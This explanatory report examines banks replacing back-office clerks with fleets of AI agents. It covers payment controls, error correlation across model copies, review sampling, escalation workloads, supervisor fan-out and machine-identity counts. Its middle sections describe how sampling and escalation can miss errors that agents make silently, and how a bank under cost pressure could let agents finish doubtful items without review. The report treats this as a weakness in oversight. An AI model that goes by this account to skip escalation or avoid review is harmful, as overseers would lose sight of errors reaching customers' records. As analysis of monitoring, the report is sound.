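# Replacing back-office staff with large fleets of AI agents in financial institutions

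## Back-office processing and the agents that take it over

The back office of a financial firm records, checks and settles what customers and traders have asked for. Its clerks enter payment orders, compare documents with customers' declarations, fix stuck payments, and make sure that the firm's books match outside records. Financial firms have begun to hand this work to AI agents. An agent is software, built on an AI model, that carries out a task in several steps by using other systems. For example, it might open a customer's email, find the attached invoice and fill in the payment form. A firm can run many copies of the same agent at once. The copies that do one kind of work make up a fleet, and a small group of people is responsible for what the fleet does.

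Nearly half of banks and insurers are already creating jobs for supervisors of AI agents, according to the Capgemini Research Institute's *World Cloud Report for Financial Services 2026*, cited by the trade publication CIO Dive. To understand what these supervisors will take over, it helps to know what the clerks did and who caught their mistakes.

### One payment through a staffed processing centre

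If an importer in Ohio asked its bank to send $48,000 to a supplier in Poland, the order would go through the bank's wire room, the unit that sends and receives large payments. The FFIEC's *Wholesale Payment Systems Booklet* (2004), a handbook that US bank regulators wrote for their examiners, describes how the wire room handles such an order. The FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2025), the checklist that examiners at the US deposit insurer now use to review wire transfers, still lists the booklet as a reference and calls for much the same controls.

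The order comes in by phone, by fax, online or across a counter, and staff record it. The bank should tape phone orders and keep the tapes for at least 30 days. A clerk then checks that the signature matches the list on file and that a company resolution authorizes this person to order payments. Sometimes the clerk also calls the company back to confirm the order. Next, an operator enters the details into a payment terminal. A different employee at a second terminal checks that the order is accurate and that the sender had the authority to give it before it leaves the bank. Software posts the payment by taking the money from the importer's account and entering the transaction in the general ledger, the bank's master set of accounts. Finally, staff reconcile the payments by comparing the bank's list with a record from another system and checking the messages' sequence numbers for gaps, which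 point to missing messages.

Sending a payment takes so much care because a transfer on Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, is final and irrevocable once it settles, and a single transfer can be as large as a cent under a billion dollars. For a payment to Poland, the Ohio bank would probably send its instruction over Swift, the messaging network that banks share, to a correspondent bank, which holds accounts for other banks and pays on their behalf. Each additional bank in the chain is another place where the payment can stop.

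Payments that do stop take a lot of manual work. According to Swift's *It's time to transform exceptions and investigations* (2025), around 1–3% of payments lead to an enquiry, and the average enquiry takes five to ten manual steps. Between 2019 and 2024 the average time to settle a cross-border payment fell from 96 hours to 24, while the average time to resolve an enquiry stayed at 200 hours. Swift's explanation is that over 72% of the data fields in cross-border enquiry messages are free text, which somebody has to read and interpret. This explanation is plausible, though Swift sells a product for handling these enquiries and so has an interest in making the present process look slow. Swift also attributes manual repair to payment data that arrive incomplete or without a fixed structure.

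The outsourcing company Infosys BPM (2022) describes how a clerk handles a payment that the system rejects with the error "No Agent Bank found". The clerk looks for the missing bank in the other fields of the message, then searches the payment system for a correspondent bank's identifier code, then checks a bank directory. If still unsure, the clerk asks the customer's relationship manager. The payment then goes through, or the clerk rejects it.

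### The controls that grew up around clerks

Clerks make mistakes and a few steal, so banks built their procedures to guard against both. The second terminal in the wire room is an example of maker-checker, the rule that one person enters a transaction and a different person approves it. Banks enforce the rule in software as well as on paper. The FFIEC's *FedLine Booklet* (2003), which covers the terminals that connect banks to the Federal Reserve, calls for access controls that let only authorised staff create, verify and send a transfer.

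Under the FDIC's checklist for separation of duties, different people should set up access rights, originate payments and approve them. An administrator who could also originate payments might create a login for a fictitious employee and use it to approve them. Small banks often lack the staff to separate these duties fully, in which case examiners look for substitutes such as dual approvals or rotation of duties.

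In double data entry, which is unrelated to double-entry bookkeeping, two workers key the same record separately, software compares the two versions, and someone resolves the differences. This works well against typing slips, because two people seldom hit the same wrong key in the same field. It works less well when a smudged 1 looks like a 7, because both workers may type 7 and the software then finds no difference. Maker-checker is weaker still, because the checker starts with the first person's answer already on the screen.

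Quality staff also recheck a sample of finished items. This lets them estimate how often a clerk or team makes mistakes, and it can reveal a form that many people misread. It is a poor way to catch any particular error, because a centre that samples 2% of its items does not recheck the other 98%.

Each login belongs to one person, so the record of a payment shows who keyed it and who approved it. Examiners check that nobody who may send wires has more than one set of credentials, and that people who have left the bank have been removed from the list of authorized users. The bank can also set a dollar limit for each employee.

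For *Some 'Real' Problems of 'Virtual' Organisation*, Hughes, Rouncefield and colleagues observed staff at a British retail bank in the 1990s, as it moved back-office work from its branches into large specialised centres. Every day, each member of staff filled in a sheet recording what they had done and how long it took, and assistant managers counted the pending work so they could share it out. Many managers thought this was a waste of time. They told the researchers that in an office that size they could see who was slacking, and that a good manager learned more by walking around.

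The same study describes an informal kind of control that isn't in any manual. Another unit sent back a records clerk's work because she had entered the wrong codes, but didn't tell her the right ones. She read the codes out to colleagues, made phone calls, and looked for a table someone had mentioned before she found out how to classify the National Bank of Greece. She also asked where the rule was written down, because there would be many more cases like it. Hughes and colleagues call these loose arrangements "constellations of assistance". They also alerted the rest of the room when one clerk was puzzled by an odd form.

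An earlier case shows how much reasoning can go into a routine item. *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983) records how an accounts payable clerk and her supervisor at a large corporation handled an overdue bill. The written procedure was to match the purchase order, the delivery record and the invoice, then pay. But the purchase order was missing. The delivery record showed eight items received, the paid file showed payment for only two of them, and the supplier insisted that the overdue bill, which covered two more, was the last. Four items had apparently never been billed. The clerk then noticed that one of the paid invoices was marked page 2, and that the tax on it was far too high for the single item listed. There had to be a page 1 listing the other four items, which had already been paid for. They decided to pay the overdue bill and ask the supplier for the missing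 page.

Suchman concluded that office workers produce an orderly file, often after the event, and that such a file does not prove that anyone followed the steps in order. Her study rests on a single episode, and she offered it as suggestive, but it bears on any attempt to automate office work from the manual. The finished file in this case would show a matched order, delivery and invoice, but not the inference about the tax.

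### Scripted robots and why they broke

Before agents, banks automated screen work with robotic process automation, or RPA. The "robot" is a script that operates a program through its ordinary screens, as a clerk would, so the bank does not have to alter the old program. Early versions recorded mouse movements and replayed them at the same coordinates. *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025) explains that later versions identify screen elements, such as a particular button or field, so the script still works if the button shifts a little.

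That helped only up to a point. A script that looks for a field called "Beneficiary" fails when a software update renames it "Payee". According to *UFO2* (2025), a paper on desktop automation, reordered buttons or relabelled menus can break a script silently, and keeping scripts correct takes frequent human work. Rastogi, Zec and Bodiu claim in *Computer use agents* that most of what large companies spend on RPA goes to the engineers who fix the robots. They work for Citi's venture-capital arm, praise the technology that would succeed RPA and give no source, so the claim is better taken as an impression from inside the industry. The custody bank BNY also had trouble with scripted robots.

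### How an agent does the same work

An agent gets its task in ordinary language. To operate a screen, the surrounding software sends the model a screenshot along with the task. The model returns one action, such as clicking a certain spot or typing some text. The software carries out the action, takes a new screenshot, and repeats the cycle until the task is done. The model handles documents in a similar way. Given an image of an invoice, for example, it returns the number, date, company and total. Where a system offers an API, an interface meant for programs, the agent can skip the screen and send its request directly. Many old banking systems have no API, which is why so many clerks still read a balance off one screen and type it into another. Rastogi and colleagues expect agents to be used first for this kind of work, such as pulling data from public registers into the case file for a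 new account.

*Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) compares a commercial software robot from UiPath with an Anthropic agent on three practice tasks. The robot completed all 30 of its runs. On a price-watching task, the agent succeeded in nine of ten runs and took about twice as long as the robot. On a task that involved reading four invoices, it succeeded in six of ten runs and took 203 seconds per run, compared with the robot's 20. However, the invoice robot took about four hours to build, while the agent's instructions took about 15 minutes to write. The third task was a web form whose fields changed places every round. The agent handled the moving fields but froze before the end of its only run. With so few runs, the difference in reliability is not statistically significant, and the agent's model, from May 2025, is now old.

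A more recent comparison, *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026), tested a robot and an agent on fetching scan reports for 69 patients in a medical office, and repeated the test a week later. Logging in to an old portal, finding a person and downloading the right documents is close to a bank clerk's work.

| | Scripted robot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions to download or leave a document | 98.9% | 96.5% |
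| Average time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.03 | $0.19 |
| Reports missed, first round | 0 | 5 |
| Reports missed, second round | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows matter most for a bank. The agent missed five reports in one week and none in the other, although the patients and instructions were the same. (The paper also reports that both programs achieved a complete download for every registered patient, which is hard to reconcile with the five misses.) A script that handles an item correctly once will normally do so again if nothing else changes, but a bank cannot assume that of an agent. The comparison is limited because the agent ran on a small, cheap model and the portal's layout never changed, so the agent's supposed advantage in handling layout changes was not tested.

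Stronger models have narrowed some of these gaps without closing them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hands Banks a Shortcut Around Billion-Dollar Core Rewrites* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finishes a screen task in about half the time its predecessor took, but even the best AI completes fewer than a third of long, realistic jobs.

In practice, firms mix the two. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes how many established robot platforms now include steps that call an agent, for example to summarise an incoming message or route it to the right employee. Schulz and colleagues similarly used the model for navigation and fixed code for filtering and downloading within their agent.

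When an agent cannot finish an item or is not allowed to, it hands the item to a person. This is called escalation, and UiPath's *About agents* lists it among the differences between agents and robots. A firm can set rules for when to escalate, such as for every payment above 100,000 dollars or every missing account number. It can also let the model stop when an item looks doubtful, much as the clerk at the British bank turned to her colleagues. The second method fails when the model misreads a field and nothing in its output marks the reading as doubtful, because the item then never reaches a person.

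### Four numbers for one fleet

Public statements about how many agents a bank has are hard to compare because "agent" can mean several things. It can mean an agent type, which is one design with its instructions and permissions. It can also mean an instance, which is one running copy. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses the word in this second sense, defining an agent as one continuously running session of a model. Its estimate that two years of chip production could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models therefore refers to how many sessions the hardware could run, not how many agents are at work. A bank's figure may also count agent identities, which are the credentials agents use to log in. These belong to the much larger class of machine identities, which includes every credential that software uses to log in and act,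 including those of ordinary servers and scripts.

Microsoft distinguishes most of these in Entra Agent ID, its product for managing agents' access to company systems. A "blueprint" defines a type, and a company can create many agent identities from one blueprint. The identities have no passwords or keys of their own and log in with tokens that the blueprint issues. But the counts can still be confused. Microsoft's overview of the concepts refers to "multiple agent instances, each with distinct identities", which fits a setup where every copy has its own identity, but many copies can also share one. According to Microsoft, one of its activity logs also records requests from agent identities as coming from applications, so identifying the agents requires a second log.

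The number of agents at a bank can vary widely depending on what is counted. Suppose a bank designs three payment agents, one to read incoming messages, one to repair faulty payments and one to reconcile accounts. It installs each agent in four regional centres and gives each installation its own identity, for a total of twelve identities. At ten on a busy Monday, 600 copies are running. Five people supervise the deployment, which also relies on 88 other credentials for databases, servers and a few leftover scripted robots.

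| What the bank counts | Number | Per supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent types | 3 | 0.6 |
| Agent identities | 12 | 2.4 |
| All machine identities | 100 | 20 |
| Running instances, Monday at ten | 600 | 120 |

The bank could truthfully say it has three, twelve or 600 agents, depending on what it counts. Published ratios of machines to employees are mostly based on machine identities. In this example, that would give a ratio of 20 to one, which is a poor measure of how much work the five supervisors have to watch. Examiners want each person to have a single set of credentials, but in the table an average of 50 copies act under each identity.

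By evening the 600 may have dropped to 30 while the other three numbers stay the same. Schulz and colleagues ran their programs in containers, sealed packages that hold a program and whatever it needs, which a cloud operator can start or stop quickly. A bank can add or remove a hundred instances in minutes, whereas recruiting and training a hundred clerks takes months, during which supervisors learn whose work needs a second look. A daily quota on calls to the model did limit Schulz and colleagues to 16 patients a day, but a large bank can buy a bigger quota more easily than it can find experienced staff.

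The change raises four questions for the five supervisors. How much of the work of 600 copies can they monitor when they can no longer walk around to check it? How can they find an error if every copy uses the same model and may misread a form in the same way? Can they use the audit trail, which records who or what did each step and on whose authority, to tell which of the 50 copies sharing an identity did a particular step? And which person is accountable when the supplier in Poland does not get the 48,000 dollars?

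## How errors and review work add up when one model does every clerk's job

In an invented example, 1,000 clerks at a processing centre each enter 400 records a day and get 0.5% of them wrong. Together they enter 400,000 records a day and make about 2,000 errors. The bank then replaces them with 1,000 instances of one agent, which process the same number of records but get only 0.1% wrong, or 400 a day. Real error rates depend heavily on the documents.

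The clerks' errors have little in common. One clerk types 84 for 48, and another skips a line. The agents' errors may be much more alike. Suppose 2,000 of the day's invoices come from customers who put the day first in dates, while the agent tends to read the month first. It can then record an invoice dated 03/04, meaning 3 April, as one from 4 March. An address or the language sometimes indicates the right order, and dates after the 12th can't be misread this way because there is no 13th month. On an average day the fleet gets 300 of these invoices wrong. The other 100 errors have various causes.

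So the bank has a fifth of the errors it had before, but three quarters of them are the same error.

### How bad a bad day can get

How much the daily total moves around depends on whether the workers have their bad days together. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, r. It is 0 if one worker's bad day gives no clue to another's, and 1 if all of them have good and bad days in step. When every pair among n workers has the correlation r, their average error rate varies from day to day as much as the average of only

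n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent workers. At r = 0.1, the 1,000 instances count as about 10. Adding more instances hardly changes this, since the result can never exceed 1/r. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish and applies it to a panel of nine AI models, which turn out to count as about two.

A small r adds a lot to the variance of the total because there are so many pairs of workers. The variance contains one term for each worker, plus a term r times as large for each worker paired with each of the others. A thousand workers make 999,000 such pairings. At r = 0.1, the pairings contribute 99,900 units of variance, while the workers on their own contribute 1,000. The formula assumes that all workers vary equally and that every pair is equally correlated. No real workforce quite meets these assumptions, but the formula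 gives the right order of magnitude.

If the clerks err independently, the standard deviation of their daily error total is about 45, and they make between 1,900 and 2,100 errors on nearly every day. For agents, the standard deviation would be 20 if they erred independently, but it is about 210 at a correlation of r = 0.1.

The total can still exceed 2,000 on some days, even though 400 plus two or three times 210 is far below that, because r does not determine how bad the worst days are. The total might vary between roughly 0 and 800. Or the agents might make about 390 errors on 249 working days of the year and 3,700 on the remaining one, when a large customer changes its invoice form. Both patterns have an average of 400 and an r of 0.1. In the second, the fleet has one day far worse than any the clerks are likely to have, and the bank could not predict it from the average.

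Clerks aren't fully independent either. They learn from the same manual, and a badly designed form will mislead many of them. Even an r of 0.001 would make the 1,000 clerks count as 500 independent ones and raise their standard deviation from 45 to 63. The two workforces differ in degree, but the difference is large if the agents share a model and a set of instructions.

### What a second reading catches

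Double entry depends on a different correlation, the one between errors in two readings of the same record. If two independent readers are each wrong on 0.5% of records, both are wrong on 0.0025%, or 10 of 400,000 records a day. Fewer than 10 get through, because two clerks seldom make the same typing slip and double entry catches entries that differ. If the second reader instead repeats 60% of the first one's errors, with the same wrong value each time, 0.3% of records get through with errors. That is 1,200 a day, or 120 times the number that both independent readers get wrong.

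Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general rule for two readers with error rates p₁ and p₂. The share of items on which both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the shared error rate if the readers were independent, and the second is the amount that correlation adds. The total cannot exceed the smaller of the two readers' error rates. In their example, where the readers are wrong 10% and 5% of the time, the shared error rate can range from 0.5% if the readers are independent to 5% if the worse reader makes every error that the better one makes. In the invented centre, a repeat rate of 60% at an error rate of 0.5% corresponds to an r of just under 0.6.

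The same calculation for the agents gives an uncomfortable result.

| Two readers of every record | Each reader wrong | Errors both make alike, per day | Disagreements to resolve, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, as accurate as clerks | 0.5% | 10 | 3,980 |
| Second repeats 60% of first's errors | 0.5% | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Independent, as accurate as agents | 0.1% | 0.4 | 799 |
| Second repeats 60% of first's errors | 0.1% | 240 | 320 |

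When two agents read the same items and share 60% of their errors, they miss 24 times as many errors as two independent clerks, even though each agent makes a fifth as many errors as a clerk. To match the clerks, the second agent could repeat no more than 2.5% of the first one's errors. With 60% shared, the agents disagree 320 times, compared with nearly 4,000 for the clerks, which a manager could easily take as a sign of quality.

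The 60% is an assumption, but measurements of single models give similar figures. In *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels*, Xu and Wang (2026) tested a model that reads screenshots of simulated phone apps. When it misread an item in one session, it misread the same item in another session 73% of the time, compared with the 31% expected from independent errors at the same rate. With some randomness added to the model's output, the figure was still 61%. When it got the same piece of text wrong twice, it wrote the same wrong text 98.9% of the time. The model was small and worked on half-size images, and the simulated apps draw a repeated screen identically, so scanned invoices might give lower figures. But larger models behave similarly on at least one visual puzzle. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), when two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong answer in 42–74%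 of cases, depending on the model.

*From Judgments to Issues* (2026), however, describes running one model twice over 50 court judgments to list the legal issues in each. The two runs matched less well (78% on a standard measure of overlap) than two human experts did (88%), so a good part of the model's errors came from chance, and a second reading would expose such errors. But listing legal issues is open-ended, while reading a date leaves much less room for chance, so the screen-reading results are probably the better guide to data entry.

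Having the same model read a document more than twice adds little. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, had a model extract figures repeatedly from the same synthetic documents and estimated the correlation of its extraction errors at 0.72. By the formula for n workers, 32 such readings are worth about 1.4 independent ones. A program that treats them all as independent states ranges that are far too narrow. In Bara's tests, the program's range contained the true value 94% of the time with one reading and 26% with 32.

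A bank could instead buy its second reading from a different developer. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors but barely reduced the number of errors they shared. That result may not carry over to a payments centre, because their models were wrong often enough for the first term of the formula to account for about half of the shared errors. At an error rate of 0.5%, the first term almost vanishes and shared errors come to roughly r times the error rate. Halving r should then nearly halve the errors that get past both models. But it is hard to find a second model that is different enough, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

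Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't require correct answers. They put a claim and its opposite to both models. A model that accepts both claims is wrong about one, so if both models do this, they must share an error. In an illustration with 100 such pairs and ten shared errors, the check detects six. In the other four, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which the check can't distinguish from a correct answer. The date error would probably be one of these. An agent that reverses the day and month will accept that an April invoice is from March and reject that it is from April, and so will a second agent with the same error.

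### How many records someone has to open

Since a second reading by the same model misses most of the shared errors, people still have to look at finished records. The chance that one randomly chosen record is right is 1 − p, where p is the error rate. The chance that n of them are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A reviewer who checks n records has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of finding at least one error, where p is the error rate. This chance reaches 95% when (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 0.05, which for small p happens when n is about 3/p (3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly). The reviewer therefore needs about 600 records at the clerks' error rate of 0.5%, and about 3,000 at the agents' rate of 0.1%. At two minutes per record, that is 20 hours of checking for the clerks and 100 hours for the more accurate agents.

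If reviewers check 3,000 records and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, but that could still mean nearly 400 errors a day. The 95% figure assumes that reviewers notice every error in the records they check. If they notice only four in five, they need to check 3,750 records to reach the same confidence.

The date error affects 300 of 400,000 records, or 0.075%. Reviewers picking records at random would have to open about 4,000, which takes 133 hours, to have a 95% chance of seeing one example. But 15% of the 2,000 invoices that put the day first are wrong, so a reviewer who samples only those needs to open 20 for the same chance. The reviewer can do that in 40 minutes and will probably find about three errors that look the same.

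The bank doesn't know in advance which invoices to check, but it can divide the day's records into, say, 50 groups by customer region and document type and check 20 from each. Checking these 1,000 records takes about 33 hours. If the invoices that put the day before the month form one of the groups, the bank has a 96% chance of catching the date error, compared with 53% if it picks 1,000 records at random.

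The advantage comes from checking a larger share of the records in small groups. The average group has 8,000 records, while the invoices that put the day first number only 2,000. If a fault affected a group of 40,000 records, 20 checks would examine fewer of them than random picking would, so a bank has reason to use both methods. The groups also have to match the kinds of records the model gets wrong. Sorting by payment size would spread the date errors over all 50 groups and gain nothing.

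*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) reports that when software extracts figures from scientific papers, errors cluster by paper, by period and by whether the figure came from text, a table or a scanned image. In Xu and Wang's tests, 93% of the reader's errors on new tasks were on screen items it had misread before, though those items made up only 36% of what it read. If invoice errors follow the same pattern, the best place to look for further errors is where reviewers have already found them. Looking only there would miss new kinds of error, such as those that appear when a customer changes its form, so new forms need their own checks.

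Sampling also roughly limits the damage. If reviewers open a fraction f of all records at random, the bank will on average produce 1/f wrong records of a given kind by the time a reviewer opens the first one. This holds however rare the fault is, because a rare fault takes longer to find but also produces wrong records more slowly. At a 2% sample, the average is 50 wrong records. In the invented centre, a 2% sample is 8,000 records a day and would take 36 full-time reviewers. A sample of 400 records a day would take only two, but the average would rise to 1,000 wrong records.

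### The items that agents hand back

Escalations add more work than sampling does. If the fleet escalates 2% of its records, people receive 8,000 items a day. At three minutes each, these take 400 hours, or about 53 reviewers working 7.5 hours a day. Another 13 could check the 3,000 randomly sampled records. Even with this review work, the bank would need only 66 people where it had 1,000.

Those 53 reviewers would have to be busy all the time, however. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), a paper on people who supervise several drones, cites studies in which operators did markedly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Holding the reviewers to 70% would take 76 of them. The escalation rate matters even more. At 1% the centre needs 27 fully busy reviewers, and at 5% it needs 133. A bank under pressure to cut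 costs can reduce the number from 133 to 27 by letting agents finish more doubtful items alone, but this leaves errors in the finished records instead of sending them to reviewers.

Escalations also tend to cluster. When a customer changes its form, every instance that processes the new form may stop at the same field. If the instances' daily escalations have a correlation of 0.1, a day two standard deviations above the average brings about 9,900 items instead of 8,000, enough work for 66 reviewers. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents competing for one person who can answer at most one question at a time. A question that an agent could have settled by searching may delay one that only a person can answer. The best time for an agent to ask therefore depends on what the other agents need to ask, but an instance processing its own invoices has no information about those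 questions unless the bank builds a common queue with priorities.

Research on robots offers a formula for how many machines one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number the fan-out and calculate it as

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (also called "interaction effort") is how long a person needs to get it going again. In the invented centre, each instance escalates eight records in a 7.5-hour day, or one every 56 minutes. If it stops for the three minutes a reviewer needs, its neglect time is 53 minutes and the fan-out is just under 19. Dividing 1,000 instances by the fan-out gives 53 reviewers again.

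But the agreement depends on the speed of the agents. If the bank runs 100 faster instances that do 4,000 records each, every instance escalates 80 records a day and the fan-out falls to about 1.9 agents per person. The same 8,000 items still arrive and the same 53 people can handle them, even though the lower fan-out makes supervision look ten times harder. The workload for a queue of records depends on the number of records, the share escalated and the minutes each escalated record takes, so the number of agents one person "supervises" is a nearly meaningless measure of it.

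The formula also assumes that someone can tell when neglect time has run out. In Olsen and Goodrich's example, a robot drives until it hits an obstacle and then stops, though they acknowledge that a robot can seem to make good progress while driving into a dead end. An agent that misreads a date keeps working. If neglect time is measured by escalations, an agent that never asks for help has an infinite neglect time and therefore an infinite fan-out, even if it is putting errors into the records.

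Later work on robots dealt with part of this. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood found that their first measurements of neglect time were too long, partly because people did not trust the robots and stepped in early. They switched to measuring how long a robot stayed active between commands. They also noted that interaction time should grow with the number of robots, because the person has to work out which robot needs attention and recall what it was doing. A reviewer who moves from a Polish invoice to a Brazilian tax form has the same problem.

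Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to interaction time in the formula. A drone waits when several need help at once, or when the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Including this waiting time cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mainly because of unnoticed problems. A drone loses time while it waits, but an AI agent can set the record aside and start on the next, so queues in a bank produce late payments instead of idle agents. Problems also go unnoticed in a bank, and adding reviewers to the escalation queue does not help with those.

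### One correction for every instance

A good reply to much of this is that shared errors are easier to fix. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to building software that processes text, recommends working on systematic errors first because one fix resolves many failures. Random errors have no common cause to remove. In the invented centre, adding a line to the agent's instructions about which customers write the day before the month could remove 300 of the 400 daily errors by the afternoon, which no training course would do for 1,000 clerks.

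Xu and Wang's experiment supports the reply. They corrected their screen reader with about 2,000 screenshots and the right reading of each, and the agent then completed 81% of new tasks. When they instead used the same number of screenshots to train the model that decides what to tap, the agent completed 56%. The corrected reader also improved all three of the decision-making models they tried by at least 24 percentage points, without any change to those models. On apps that the 2,000 screenshots did not cover, the reader made fewer errors but the agent's success rate did not measurably change, so the correction measurably helped the agent only on apps for which somebody already had the right readings.

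It can work for past records too. Suppose reviewers who open 400 random records a day take ten working days to find the date error, by which time about 3,000 records are wrong. The bank can find them without searching all four million records, because swapping the day and month produces a different valid date only when the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month. About 36% of the dates in a year meet that condition, so a search of the affected customers' invoices returns about 7,200 records, which the corrected agent can read again. No such search would find clerks' scattered typing errors. The reply is therefore right for a fault like this one, provided the bank has kept the original invoices and can still correct whatever followed from the wrong dates.

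Several well-documented faults failed one of those tests. The web article *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* describes a bug that made office scanners replace some digits with others, typically a 6 with an 8, in copies that looked clean. The bug was eight years old when it came to light in 2013, after a scanned building plan gave a large room a smaller area than the room next to it. Xerox began releasing patches within a month, but without a central list of customers, nobody knew how many machines still had the bug. The patches also couldn't recover the right number if someone had thrown away the paper original.

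A shared fault can be hard to notice even when a company is looking for it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that degraded the answers of its Claude models in August and September 2025. The first initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic across its servers later raised that to 16% in the worst hour. The three bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports looked like random variation, and the company's own tests did not catch the problem. Customers using the same model did not all get the same faults, and the fix for the first bug reached some platforms nearly two weeks before others. A bank that rents its model from such a supplier has to detect a fault without seeing the servers, then wait for the supplier to fix it.

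A fix applied to every instance can also introduce a new fault in every instance. While correcting one problem, Anthropic removed an old workaround that had been hiding a deeper bug. In the invented centre, an instruction to read dates with the day first would correct the errors on European invoices but, if worded carelessly, could cause the agents to misread American ones. Because the centre handles far more American invoices, the fix could cause more errors than it removed. Testing the change on a few instances first would reduce this risk, but the rest would keep making the original error a little longer.

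Some harm also remains after an error is corrected. At Wells Fargo, a tool for assessing struggling mortgage customers overestimated attorneys' fees. Fortune (2018) reported that the bank wrongly refused to change the loan terms or repayment plans of 870 customers between 2010 and 2018, and about 545 of them lost their homes. The bank had corrected a first error in October 2015, according to the radio station WFAE, but it found a related one only after a wider review, which raised the count from 625 customers to 870. The bank was able to search its records for everyone affected, but the correction came too late for the customers who had already lost their homes.

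The episode at the credit bureau Equifax lasted about three weeks, less time than the other cases. National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* dates it from 17 March to 8 April 2022 and traces it to a single code change, which lowered the credit scores of about 76,000 New Yorkers. According to the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, coding errors at Equifax produced wrong scores for several hundred thousand people across the country. By the time Equifax fixed the code, lenders and insurers had used the wrong scores to set prices in contracts held in their own systems. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports* records that Equifax agreed to accept claims for reimbursement until the end of 2024, more than two years after the fix.

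## Surveys of how many machine identities there are for each employee

Banks rarely publish how many running agents each supervisor is responsible for. People tend to quote the ratio of machine identities to employees instead, which is supposedly 96 to one for financial firms. These ratios count all kinds of software credentials, so they don't measure how many AI agents there are for each employee. They also come from companies that sell products for managing those credentials.

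### Where the ratios come from

Across all industries, organisations had 82 machine identities for each employee in 2025, according to CyberArk's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025). CyberArk sells software that controls who and what can log in to a company's systems. For the survey, the market research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 2,600 cybersecurity decision-makers at organisations with 500 or more employees. Vanson Bourne's *2025 Identity Security Landscape* (2025) describes these as interviews, so the ratio depends on what respondents knew or guessed about their own systems. Few of them can have known the number, because only 5.7% of organisations say they can accurately list all their machine identities, according to BetaNews' *Why non-human identities are a security priority* (2025), which reports data from the security company Silverfort.

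The figure of 96 machine identities per employee comes from *96 machines per human* (Parsons, 2025). Parsons, who runs CyberArk's business with financial firms in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, does not say how many financial firms the figure covers.

Palo Alto Networks has since bought CyberArk and published the next edition of the survey under its own name, as the *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026). Vanson Bourne questioned 2,930 decision-makers for it in March and April 2026, including 374 in banking, financial services and insurance. The ratio across all industries had risen to 109 to one.

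The highest figure, 144 to one, comes from a count. *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl* (Cabra, 2025) describes an analysis of over 27 million machine identities in companies' systems in the first half of 2025 by Entro Security, which sells tools for finding and managing credentials. A count is better evidence than a guess, but these companies were Entro's customers, and a company with unusually many credentials has more reason to buy such a tool. If the ratio holds for the whole count, the 27 million identities correspond to about 190,000 people, perhaps the staff of four large banks.

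Entro Security's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025) gives Entro's ratio a year earlier as 92 to one. Veza, another company in the business, reported 17 to one in May 2024, within the same half-year. One figure is five times the other, probably because the companies counted different things or looked at different kinds of customer. The sales motive can't explain the gap, since both companies would gain from a frightening number.

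| Source | Machine identities per person | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veza | 17 | May 2024 | Vendor's own figure |
| BetaNews, on Silverfort | 50 | May 2025 | Vendor's own figure |
| CyberArk | 82 | April 2025 | Survey of 2,600 people, all industries |
| Parsons | 96 | October 2025 | CyberArk figure for financial services |
| Palo Alto Networks | 109 | March–April 2026 | Survey of 2,930 people, all industries |
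| Cabra, on Entro | 144 | First half of 2025 | Count in customers' systems |

Writers who repeat these figures often omit the information in the last column. For example, Ory's *Rushing Into Agentic AI*, a vendor's article for financial firms, presents the 144-to-one ratio as cross-industry data without mentioning that it comes from one company's customers.

### What the machines are

Most of the "machines" are ordinary service accounts, API keys and certificates. A service account is a login that belongs to a program. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with a request, and a certificate is a file that a server uses to prove its identity. Suppose a bank's payment-matching software runs on 20 servers, each with its own certificate. The software also has two service accounts for two databases and four keys for outside systems. That makes 26 machine identities without any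 AI.

The total also depends on each vendor's own counting rules, such as whether to include a token that expires after an hour. If a cloud system starts 500 short-lived copies of a program, one vendor might count 500 identities and another just one.

At 96 machine identities per employee, a bank with 48,100 employees, about the size of BNY, would have 4.6 million machine identities. BNY counts its "digital employees" in the hundreds, so there would be thousands of machine identities for every agent it reports. Even if each digital employee ran as 1,000 copies with separate logins, agents would hold only a minority of the 4.6 million.

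### The claim of 79 agents per person

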